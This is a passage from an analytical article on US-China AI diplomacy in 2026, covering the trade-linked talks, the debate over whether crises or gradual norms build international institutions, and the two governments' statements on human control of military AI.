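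Both governments also had ordinary political reasons to talk. Trump's party had just lost ground in the midterm elections, and both sides wanted to preserve a trade truce. The AI dialogue began inside the trade talks, and the Treasury Secretary leads it for the United States. In Shenzhen, Trump told Xi that there would never be a problem "as long as you and I are in charge". If the talks depend mainly on good relations between the two men, they will probably stop when those relations worsen, whereas talks driven by fear of AI should survive a quarrel over trade. The truce runs only until 10 January 2027, so evidence of which reason matters more may come soon.

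### Crisis or small steps

Chesterman does not expect much from diplomacy of this kind. Like Wilkinson and colleagues at Chatham House, he thinks major change in international institutions requires a crisis. The First World War led to the League of Nations, the Second to the United Nations, and the bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki to the International Atomic Energy Agency. He accepts that states acted quickly to protect the ozone layer. But they have still not done enough about climate change, despite a fairly clear scientific consensus, and AI is moving faster with no consensus at all.

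A list that starts from successful institutions leaves out the crises that produced none. COVID-19 was among the worst disasters in decades, and the main treaty written in response is still not in force. Institutions also form slowly after a crisis. The International Atomic Energy Agency opened in 1957, twelve years after Hiroshima, and by then the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain all had the bomb. Twelve years might be far too long to wait for a similar institution for AI.

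Matthijs Maas, whose book Chesterman was reviewing, puts more hope in gradual change. He thinks a patchwork of overlapping agreements lets states experiment and learn from each other, and that small, informal groups can establish norms that wider cooperation later builds on. He sees bans on particular uses, such as AI in the command of nuclear weapons, as more promising than bans on techniques. Chesterman replies that norms take time to develop, and that the world may not have enough time.

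The American and Chinese statements on human control offer some support for Maas. The rule covered only nuclear weapons in 2024 but every major military operation two years later, and it survived a change of American president. However, the wider rule has weaker backing. Both governments included the nuclear rule in their published accounts of the Lima meeting, while the wider one rests on what Bessent told a television interviewer.

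The wider rule is also much easier to evade. Everyone can recognise the launch of a nuclear weapon, but governments may disagree about which operations are major. An officer who approves a machine's recommendation in two seconds still counts as "involved". Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that without clear limits, commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on the machine's recommendations. He expects AI mistakes to kill people repeatedly "until a catastrophic error forces everyone to reconsider", and wants experts to work out in advance how such an error could start or prolong a war.

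Small diplomatic steps can make it easier to reach agreement after a crisis. Washington and Moscow set up their hotline in June 1963, eight months after the Cuban missile crisis, and signed a treaty banning most nuclear tests that August. Nuclear talks had been going on for years, so the negotiators had earlier work to build on when their leaders became frightened enough to agree.

For AI, that preparation would mean turning the promises of 2026 into procedures. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University told The Straits Times that frequent summits become valuable when they build enough institutional capacity that presidents don't have to settle every dispute themselves. In May, he had suggested that the two sides keep chips out of the AI dialogue to improve the atmosphere. Leaving chips out would help them agree on what to do after an accident, but they would have to discuss chips if they ever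 wanted to limit the most powerful systems. The presidents were due to meet again in December, at the G20 summit in Miami.
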